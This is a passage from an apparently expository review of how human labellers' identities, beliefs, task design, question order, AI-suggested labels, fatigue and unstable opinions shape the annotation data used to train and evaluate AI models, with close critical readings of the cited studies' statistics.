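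Small average differences can hide larger ones on particular comments. Goyal and colleagues found that the African American and control pools' mean toxicity ratings differed by at least a point, on a four-point scale, for 12.4% of comments. The differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. One comment sarcastically predicted that a man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill rather than a terrorist because he was white. All five control labellers thought it toxic, and none of the African American labellers did. Another comment complained that a news story hadn't mentioned that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American labellers thought that one toxic, and none of the control labellers did.

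These examples make sense, but they come from the 100 most extreme disagreements, and chance alone would produce some of those. If a tenth of the comments divided people evenly regardless of identity, two groups of five people would still disagree completely on about five of them. The study also doesn't show how often two random groups from the control pool would differ by a point, which would be a useful baseline. There is better evidence that identity matters: 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages were equal.

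Labellers from outside a group can miss a veiled attack on it or mistake a harmless complaint for an attack. These errors shift their average ratings in opposite directions, so a test that pools all comments that mention the group can find almost no difference between their ratings and those of group members.

### Identity or belief?

A labeller's race might matter mainly because it is linked to what the labeller believes. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, five used African American English and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group.

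Black and white labellers both found the anti-Black posts offensive, rating them 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5 on average, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The ratings were much more strongly related to labellers' beliefs. The correlation between offensiveness ratings and scores on a scale of racist beliefs was −0.51, meaning that people who scored higher on the scale tended to find the posts less offensive. Scores on the scale account for 26% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), while the labeller's race accounts for about 1%.

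The comparison probably overstates how much beliefs matter. The scale partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to find it offensive, so the scale and the rating partly measure the same opinion. Race and belief are also not independent explanations, since a person's experience of racism can shape what they believe about it.

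Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white labellers in how offensive they rated five posts in African American English. Röttger and colleagues cite contrary findings that labellers who aren't Black are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Five posts are a narrow test, but Sap and colleagues also found no racial difference in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservatives in that study rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, a difference that a developer who checked only labellers' race would have missed.

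### Can a model predict a person's labels from their group?

If group membership strongly shapes labels, knowing a person's group should help to predict that person's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model learned each person's habits from an average of about 22 ratings. They then added a component shared by everyone in the same group, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people randomly between groups and retrained the model.

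The real groups were no more useful than the shuffled ones. On a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect, the basic model scored 62.23 for women's ratings, the model with real gender groups 62.25 and the model with shuffled groups 62.41. The differences between real and shuffled groups were not statistically significant for any of the four characteristics.

The basic model already used each person's ratings of other comments, so this experiment tested only whether group membership added useful information to those ratings. The characteristics did not include race, and the comments were a general sample from social media. Orlikowski and colleagues expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups, which is where Sachdeva and colleagues found their effects.

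In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3, on five sets of ratings, including DICES, and gave it each labeller's race, age, gender and education together. This information slightly improved the model's predictions of how labellers from the training data would rate new texts. Giving it each labeller's ID number helped far more, and adding the demographic information to the ID brought no substantial further gain.

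Demographic descriptions made almost no difference for labellers who were absent from the model's training data. Further analysis suggested that the earlier improvement had come mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. Their descriptions worked like ID numbers, so the model had learned each person's habits instead of a pattern that applied to similar people.

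The result may not hold everywhere. All the labellers were American, and datasets such as DICES, with 104 people, offer few examples of each combination of characteristics. *Beyond Demographics* also cites a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein that found the opposite, with demographic information improving predictions and ID numbers making them worse. *Beyond Demographics* suggests that differences between datasets and types of model may explain the conflict, but does not establish this.

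In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in whether labellers called a tweet sexist, which leaves at most 8% for labellers' demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that labellers from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. A small group can differ sharply from the others and still account for little of the total variation.

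### How a real difference can predict so little

Black labellers rated the anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' study 0.26 points higher on average than white labellers did, but knowing a labeller's race barely helps predict that person's ratings. Within each group, ratings typically varied by about 0.86 points around the average. Guessing the overall average for every labeller is typically off by 0.869 points, and using the average for each labeller's racial group reduces that error only to 0.864.

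With ten times as many labellers, researchers could estimate the gap of 0.26 about three times as precisely, and it would look far more statistically significant. But predictions for individual labellers would hardly improve, because people within each group would vary just as much as before.

The same gap can decide the verdict of a large panel. Suppose a platform removes posts like these if their average rating is above 3.72, halfway between the two groups' averages. If ratings follow a bell curve in both groups, the chances of exceeding that limit are:

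| | White labellers | Black labellers |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 44% | 56% |
| Average of 100 labellers | 7% | 93% |

Individual differences mostly cancel out in a panel of 100, but the difference between racial groups remains. The racial make-up of a large panel can therefore greatly affect its overall vote, even when race is a very weak predictor of how any one member will vote.

Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Group averages contain some information about individuals, but often too little to change the best guess. In DICES, 39.1% of Asian labellers' ratings and 28.7% of white labellers' ratings were "unsafe", so the best guess from race alone is "not unsafe" for both groups.

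The fallacy also affects recruitment. A developer might add one Black labeller to a small white team and assume that the team now includes the Black perspective on these posts. The figures above imply a 42% chance that this person would find the posts less offensive than a randomly chosen white colleague would. Recruiting several Black labellers would better represent the range of views within the group, and asking labellers about relevant beliefs would reveal differences that race does not. Reweighting the labels by race could move the team's average, but it would also treat one person's quirks as typical of the whole group.

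## How much does the design of the task change the labels?

Researchers can randomly assign labellers to different versions of a task, though they can't randomly assign traits such as race or political outlook. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in their politics, patience and everything else that affects labels, so any difference between the groups' labels comes from either the version or chance.

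Suppose that 30% of the labels from one version of the task are "hateful", compared with 35% from the other. The estimated effect of the change is five percentage points, with a margin of error that depends mainly on how many people took part. Because each person saw only one version, this average doesn't show which particular labels would have been different. The researcher also needs to know the correct answers to tell which version is better.

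### What survey research predicts

Survey researchers have run such experiments for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply the findings to labelling. In the model they use, a person answering a question has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgement and fit that judgement to one of the options. A labeller goes wrong at the first step if they understand "harmful" differently from the developer, or at the last if none of the options matches their opinion.

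Rewording a question can change people's answers even when the meaning barely changes. Asking whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television produces different answers from asking whether it should allow them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites this example and adds that opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones. Wording should therefore affect labels for hatefulness or helpfulness more than labels for whether a photo contains a bicycle.

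Earlier questions also influence later answers. A very tall person makes others look shorter, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The opposite is an assimilation effect, as when one unethical politician makes other politicians seem less ethical.

Many people also save effort by choosing the first acceptable answer, which is called satisficing. Eye-tracking studies have found that people don't read every option when asked to select all that apply. Separate yes-or-no questions make them consider each option, but also encourage some people to say yes regardless of the content. Others learn that a "yes" leads to follow-up questions and start answering "no". Labellers have many chances to learn such shortcuts because they answer the same question repeatedly.

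Examples meant to help people answer can distort their answers. If a survey question lists only common examples of what to count, people tend to leave out less common items. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that labellers can likewise rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions.

### Hate speech on one screen or two

Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested some of these predictions in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022). They had 1,007 people label the same 20 tweets, using six versions of the task, according to Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a presentation of the results. There were three ways of asking the question, each with and without a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% of the people who had that option used it, and it didn't change the overall distribution of labels. The way of asking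 did:

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question: hate speech, offensive or neither | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first; offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first; hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Labelers trying to save effort would explain this pattern. In the second version, they avoided a further question by calling a tweet hateful, and that version produced the most hate speech labels. In the third, they avoided one by calling a tweet inoffensive, and that version left the most tweets unflagged. But the order of the questions changed along with the shortcut, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The third version also gave people no way to label a tweet as hateful but not offensive.

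The order of the tweets seemed to matter even more. Labellers called a middle group of tweets hateful 51% of the time after seeing milder ones, but only 33% of the time after seeing worse ones. This looks like a contrast effect, although Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe the evidence as preliminary. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn had earlier found in three datasets that the previous item could push the next label in either direction (*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, 2017). One labeller for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a tendency to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

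Kern and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a cleaner design. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a task covering 3,000 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each version. A tweet could be both hateful and offensive. Four of the versions asked about these in separate questions, and everyone answered both, so no answer made the task shorter.

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language |
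|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, select all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The largest gap for hate speech is 6.7 points, so one version produced a quarter more hate speech labels than another from the same tweets. Each version has about 9,000 labels, but only about 180 people produced them, and labels from the same person tend to be similar. In the 2022 experiment, differences between labellers accounted for 3% of the variation. If the same is true here, 9,000 labels are equivalent to about 3,600 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 4.6 to 8.8 points. By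 the same rough calculation, the 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two versions with two screens per tweet could easily be chance, although Kern and colleagues report it as clearly significant.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. People may have selected one category and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them exaggerate the difference between them. The hate speech button always came first, and the researchers regret not testing the reverse order. The higher rates from separate screens aren't necessarily more accurate, since yes-or-no questions can encourage people to say yes.

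### Do the differences reach the model?

Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each version and tested them on 750 other tweets, using labels from all five versions. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on flagged and unflagged tweets) of 77.2%, while the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the single-screen model did not score lowest. Training and testing on labels from the same version did not improve accuracy.

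These differences in accuracy are small, but the models' predictions differed more. For offensive language, the predictions of the four models trained on separate-screen labels agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with those of the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75). A developer who chose the single screen would therefore have got a noticeably different classifier. For hate speech, no version stood out, and Kern and colleagues don't recommend any of the five as the best.

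Adding a step before labelling can also change the labels. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared two groups of labellers, 60 whose task included a step to draw on their lived experience and 44 whose task did not. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. Ratings of the same item also varied more with the step, though part of that difference may be an artefact, because the measure of variety tends to be higher when an item has more ratings.

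The step also reduced how much labellers' backgrounds seemed to matter. Without it, people with relevant lived experience rated harm 0.20 points higher than others did. The step narrowed this gap to 0.08 because it raised the others' ratings more. A gap between groups of labellers measured with one version of a task may therefore not hold for another.

### Which response comes first?

In preference data, people may also favour a response because of its position. Suppose response X beats response Y 70% of the time when X comes second and 60% when X comes first. If each order is used equally often, X wins 65% overall, and its position moves that figure by five points either way. A developer who always put X second would see only the 70% and couldn't tell how much of it was due to quality.

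*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that labellers of an NVIDIA dataset preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Later responses may be fresher in people's minds, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Before choosing, labellers had rated the helpfulness of each response separately, and they rated the second higher in 39.3% of cases and lower in 33.9%. The similar gap fits a real difference in quality but doesn't prove one, because labellers saw both responses in the same order when they gave those ratings.

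In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the order of the responses was random. People chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, while one AI rater chose it over 60% of the time. The figure for people is evidence that they weren't biased by position only if they saw the responses in that random order. If the researchers shuffled existing preference data before showing it to the AI raters, the human figure would be about 50% however biased the original choices were.

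Cohere, a Canadian AI company, shuffles the responses before its labellers see them, according to *Command A* (2025). Shuffling stops position from consistently favouring one model. It would also let the company measure any position effect by counting how often the second response wins.

The answers labellers are allowed to give matter as well as the order. Cohere's labellers could declare a tie, but NVIDIA's had to choose unless neither response was valid. When two responses in the NVIDIA data had the same helpfulness score, labellers showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings do. They may be right, but labellers who have to choose can also base their preference on something other than helpfulness.

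### Correcting a suggested label

Many projects save time by having a model suggest a label, which a person then accepts or corrects. The risk is that people may accept a wrong suggestion. Survey researchers have seen a similar problem when interviewers remind people of their answers to an earlier survey, because people then tend to say that the old answer still applies.

Anchoring is the pull of a suggestion on people's answers. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group that works without suggestions. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) included such a group. Participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and an AI gave consistently wrong advice about one type of image. People with the AI's help made more errors on that type than people without it. Almost nobody made errors on the other types, so the task was easy.

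Noticing an AI's mistakes doesn't fully protect people from them. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), 81.6% of participants who received no warning said afterwards that they had detected errors. A warning raised this to 93% and reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) examined what makes people accept bad suggestions in a realistic labelling task. They asked 2,784 Americans to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Requiring a correction made people more likely to accept wrong figures, which fits research on how people choose answers that save effort. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

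Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes a week before the task, so the task can't have caused them. But they couldn't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may be more careful readers. The experiment shows what makes people more or less likely to accept errors, but not how many errors the suggestions caused, because every participant saw suggestions.

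Suggestions also make agreement between labelers a worse guide to quality, because several people may accept the same wrong suggestion. Beck and colleagues warn that studies that used agreement to judge suggested labels may therefore have overestimated their accuracy. They also cite research suggesting that people's errors are more systematic when they correct a model's labels than when they label from scratch.

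### Does it matter if the work came from an AI?

People may judge a suggestion differently if they believe an AI made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and others saw one that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or an AI, and the teachers then gave their own grades.

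Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when it supposedly came from an AI than when it supposedly came from a colleague. A teacher who left the grade unchanged would be three points away from the correct one. On average, teachers ended up 1.59 points away with the AI's grade and 1.39 points away with the colleague's, a raw difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points).

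For the lenient grade, the AI label made no significant difference (−0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41), but the interval doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. The separate estimates don't settle whether the two effects differ, but Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference when they analyse all the teachers together.

Random assignment supports their claim that the AI label changed the grades, but it doesn't establish why. They argue that teachers let the harsh grade stand because teachers thought the AI was more competent than a colleague, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's for both kinds of grade. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have given ratings that justified that grade.

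Other experiments have tested notices that tell people a message or image came from an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that such a notice didn't make policy messages less persuasive. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the experiment involved more than 1,500 Americans, most of whom believed the notice. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points regardless of their supposed author. By contrast, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments with 7,579 people that notices on AI-generated images reduced belief in the accompanying claims.

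Neither result is direct evidence of how labellers would rate the quality of a response. Labellers who compare chatbot answers usually know that both came from an AI, so that belief can't bias them towards either one. It could affect their ratings when one response comes from a person, or when they are checking another rater's work.

### Fatigue and distress

Long sessions may change labels too. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, people who went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, flagged fewer on the second pass. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. The researchers suspect fatigue but haven't tested for it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite another study in which labellers became less likely to flag tweets as the task went on, though the reason couldn't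 be determined from that study's design.

Presenting tweets in a random order ensures that labellers don't flag fewer over time just because milder tweets appear later. But they could still flag fewer because they get tired, grow more tolerant of abuse or understand the definition better. To isolate tiredness, a researcher could give randomly chosen labellers a break halfway through and see whether their labels return to the earlier pattern.

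Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressing work has a more specific effect. They suggest that labellers under sustained strain come to prefer chatbot responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. The average shift in the preference data would be:

average shift = share of choices made under strain × change in those choices

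As a hypothetical example, if strain affected 20% of choices and made labellers 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating response in those cases, they would pick it three percentage points more often overall.

There is good evidence that content moderation can cause psychological strain, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels, so that link remains a hypothesis. They propose examining the emotional style of public models but acknowledge that this couldn't identify the cause, since a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose.

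A company could first check its own records to see whether individual labellers' preferences change as they see more distressing material. Even a clear trend would be ambiguous, because the labellers who see the most such material may also get different prompts, and those who find it hardest may quit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore suggest a controlled comparison of labelling under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because the study could retraumatise people.

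A gentler test would use work that labellers already do. A company could randomly assign each labeller to do a distressing batch either before or after a fixed set of comparisons, then compare how often the two groups choose the validating response. If strain raised that rate from 50% to 65%, about 170 independent choices in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would need more choices if each labeller made several, and it would measure only the immediate effect of one batch, not the effect of months of such work.

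## Do labellers hold the opinions they report?

Two people who label a response differently may both be reporting firm opinions, but if one person gives the same response two different labels, at least one of those labels probably doesn't reflect a settled opinion. Survey researchers found by interviewing the same people repeatedly that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and some AI researchers suspect that labellers do the same.

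### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

People might simply have changed their minds over time. In that case, their answers in 1958 should have predicted their answers in 1960 better than those from 1956 did, but the two earlier sets predicted the last equally well. Converse concluded that some people had a fixed opinion and most of the others answered at random. If the first group's share is s, then:

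share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

If 13 in 20 people (65%) give the same answer when asked a two-option question twice, and those without a fixed opinion answer at random, then only 30% had a fixed opinion. Researchers call an answer from someone who holds no opinion a non-attitude.

Carelessness can't fully explain these results, because the same people's party loyalties were much more stable, as were the policy answers of people who had raised the issue themselves earlier in the interview. But *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examined the same interviews and rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because someone can hold an attitude and still vary in how they express it.

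People may also form an opinion only when someone asks for it. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price for the riskier one.

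Asking people to set a price led them to start from the amount they could win, while asking them to choose led them to give more weight to the chance of winning. Economists tried to eliminate the effect with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but it persisted until experimenters combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about what a person cares about, but it may change if the question is asked differently. For example, a labeller could give one response a higher rating and then choose the other in a direct comparison.

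### Labelling the same item twice

How often labellers give the same item the same label again depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one labeller marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which many phrases recur. When a phrase came up again weeks or months later, the new grammatical labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. Formulaic phrases are probably the easiest to label consistently.

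Judgements of meaning are less stable. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two labellers scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.58 for one labeller and 0.42 for the other. In the second round, the two labellers' scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, although labellers had barely agreed on these texts in the first. Two people answering at random would not agree that well. The labellers may have needed practice to learn what the scale meant, so poor consistency doesn't always mean that a labeller has no opinion.

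*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The sequence of roles was much the same, but it started one step earlier or later. A simple count of matching labels would not show how similar the two readings were.

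Another way to test a preference is to see whether people notice when someone switches their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain their choice. In four comparisons per person, the next page showed the rejected response as if it were the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

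The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember which text they had preferred. Some who hadn't reported a swap still drew on the original response in their explanations. Participants also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that the responses in many pairs were similar in quality. The experiment is good evidence that people often choose without much commitment, but it doesn't show that they had no reason for their original choice.

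### Four kinds of answer

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should ask whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The researchers looked for inconsistency in two public datasets.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people to hold conversations with 21 language models and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the participants. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

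Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

They then examined 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted the cases into four types:

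| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion to report | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or a failure to read | 4 | A response that merely repeated the user's prompt | 47 and 1 |
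| Genuine preference that hasn't fully settled | 1 | A response agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63 and 85 |

Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training. A developer should exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the task or screen the labellers when artefacts appear.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether labellers scored prompts differently when the wording changed but the request was, in the researchers' judgement, equivalent. One prompt asked for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. Another asked for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One labeller scored the first 100 and the second 0. Across three pairs judged equivalent, the two scores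 differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

### What the inconsistency rates include

The headline rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only three of the seven PluriHarms pairs were meant to be equivalent. In the other four, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to get a higher harm rating, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of animal abuse. Their detailed results imply that in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the labeller rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. For the three equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of comparisons.

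The PRISM rate has a similar problem. Only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs contained identical responses, so many of the others may reflect real differences between responses. An appendix gives a much higher rate, about 55%, based on 43,933 pairs. These probably include many different responses to the same prompt, which people had good reason to rate differently. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), PRISM participants rated the responses they chose 81.7 on average and the rest 54.1.

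The 44 identical cases avoid this problem, but they can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having inconsistent scores. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of those cases, not of all labels. Calculating how common they are would also require the number of identical responses that people scored consistently.

The analysis also assumes that people rated these identical responses on separate occasions, but they may not have. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two responses at a time from the same model, and a short prompt could easily produce the same response twice. In one example, a user thanked the model and received a reply about "better investing your money", which the user scored 100 in one rating and 50 in the other. That user probably saw both copies together, since the same reply about investing would be unlikely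 to appear in two conversations. Participants had to choose one response before continuing, so some may have given one of two identical responses a lower score only for that reason. Even if the ratings were separate, they were probably minutes apart, because the whole task took about 70 minutes on average.

Assigning the four types also takes judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues considered whether someone could plausibly hold a preference about each exchange. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes. They present the close link between content and type as evidence that the types are meaningful, but they had used the content to assign the types. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can tell from ratings what a labeller was thinking. Someone who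 scores a greeting 10 and then 100 may have no opinion about it, or may have stopped paying attention because the exchange was so trivial.

### Are consistent labellers harsher?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that labellers who were less consistent about harm tended to give lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms labellers rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers report that filtering out the less consistent labellers raises the average rating and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

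The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five people who voted on whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Panels of more consistent labellers reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels of less consistent labellers did so on 11 prompts. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published 18.6% may combine the two figures.

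Even 17 reversals may be more than ordinary data would produce, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which a small change in the panel can reverse the verdict. Drawing panels from random halves of the labellers would show how many reversals occur without filtering for consistency.

A larger problem is how this analysis measures consistency. It doesn't use repeated prompts, or even equivalent ones. Instead, it groups prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculates:

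inconsistency ratio = variance of a labeller's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that labeller's ratings

A ratio near 0 means that someone rates all prompts on a theme alike. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful labeller should notice. Consider two invented labellers:

| Prompt | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
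| Harmless question about children | 90 | 10 |
| Dangerous request about children | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless question about privacy | 30 | 10 |
| Dangerous request about privacy | 30 | 90 |
| **Inconsistency ratio** | **0** | **1.5** |

Labeller A reacts only to the theme and gets a perfect consistency score, while Labeller B distinguishes the harmless questions from the dangerous requests and appears less consistent than chance. The real analysis required at least five prompts per theme, but that doesn't remove the problem.

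The scale's upper limit may also explain part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings. If one person rates three prompts on a theme 60, 80 and 100, and another considers each 20 points more harmful, the second person's ratings will be 80, 100 and 100, because the scale stops at 100. Those ratings have a third of the variance, although the second person is no more consistent. Dividing by the labeller's usual variance corrects for this only if the limit reduces the variance of their ratings on other themes to the same extent.

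The results therefore don't establish that permissive ratings are less genuine, and the study had no independent standard of harm to show which labellers were right. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting labellers by these measures improves a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in labellers' inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen people in advance.

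### Carelessness, noise or no opinion?

Inattention could explain many contradictory ratings, even if labellers do hold opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. They give no figures for this, but their three equivalent pairs offer some support.

Only 5% of labellers gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The figure was 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in software and 24% for the reactor requests. If labellers were equally careless with the slider throughout, the three figures should be similar. Labellers may have been less sure what to think about technical requests, or may have read them less carefully because they were harder to understand.

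Ordinary noise is another possible explanation. Someone with a fixed opinion won't put a slider in exactly the same place twice, especially without seeing the number, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scale adds some such noise. If random error has a standard deviation of about 8 points, roughly a fifth of repeated ratings will differ by 15 points or more, which would be enough to produce PRISM's 19.9%.

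Noise doesn't explain the largest gaps as easily. If the errors in each rating followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 29% of repeated ratings would differ by more than 15 points, which matches the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms. But only about 3% would differ by more than 30 points, compared with 16.7% in the data. Something else must have caused most of those larger gaps, such as a misreading, a lapse of attention or a reaction to the wording.

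The differences in scores for the reactor requests seem to come at least partly from the wording. Labellers gave the first version an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, so the differences tended to run in one direction. Perhaps the mention of ignoring alarms made the first sound worse, or perhaps labellers saw a real difference that Ghafouri and colleagues had dismissed. Their follow-up survey is too small to settle the question. They report that about 13% of participants gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart, but that is two of 15 people.

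Developers could accept all this and keep their current practice, but add more kinds of noise to their statistical models. If someone prefers response A to response B in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this often makes sense for constructed preferences. They object to treating non-attitudes the same way, because there is no preference to estimate, however many labels a developer collects. They also object when answers depend on wording or order, because a model could learn those effects as if they were values.

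The distinction is sound in principle, but you can't tell from a single label which type it is. Repeating a question can show that an answer is unstable, but not why. It also misses consistent misreadings, such as when a labeller always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive".

### When the answer comes from an AI

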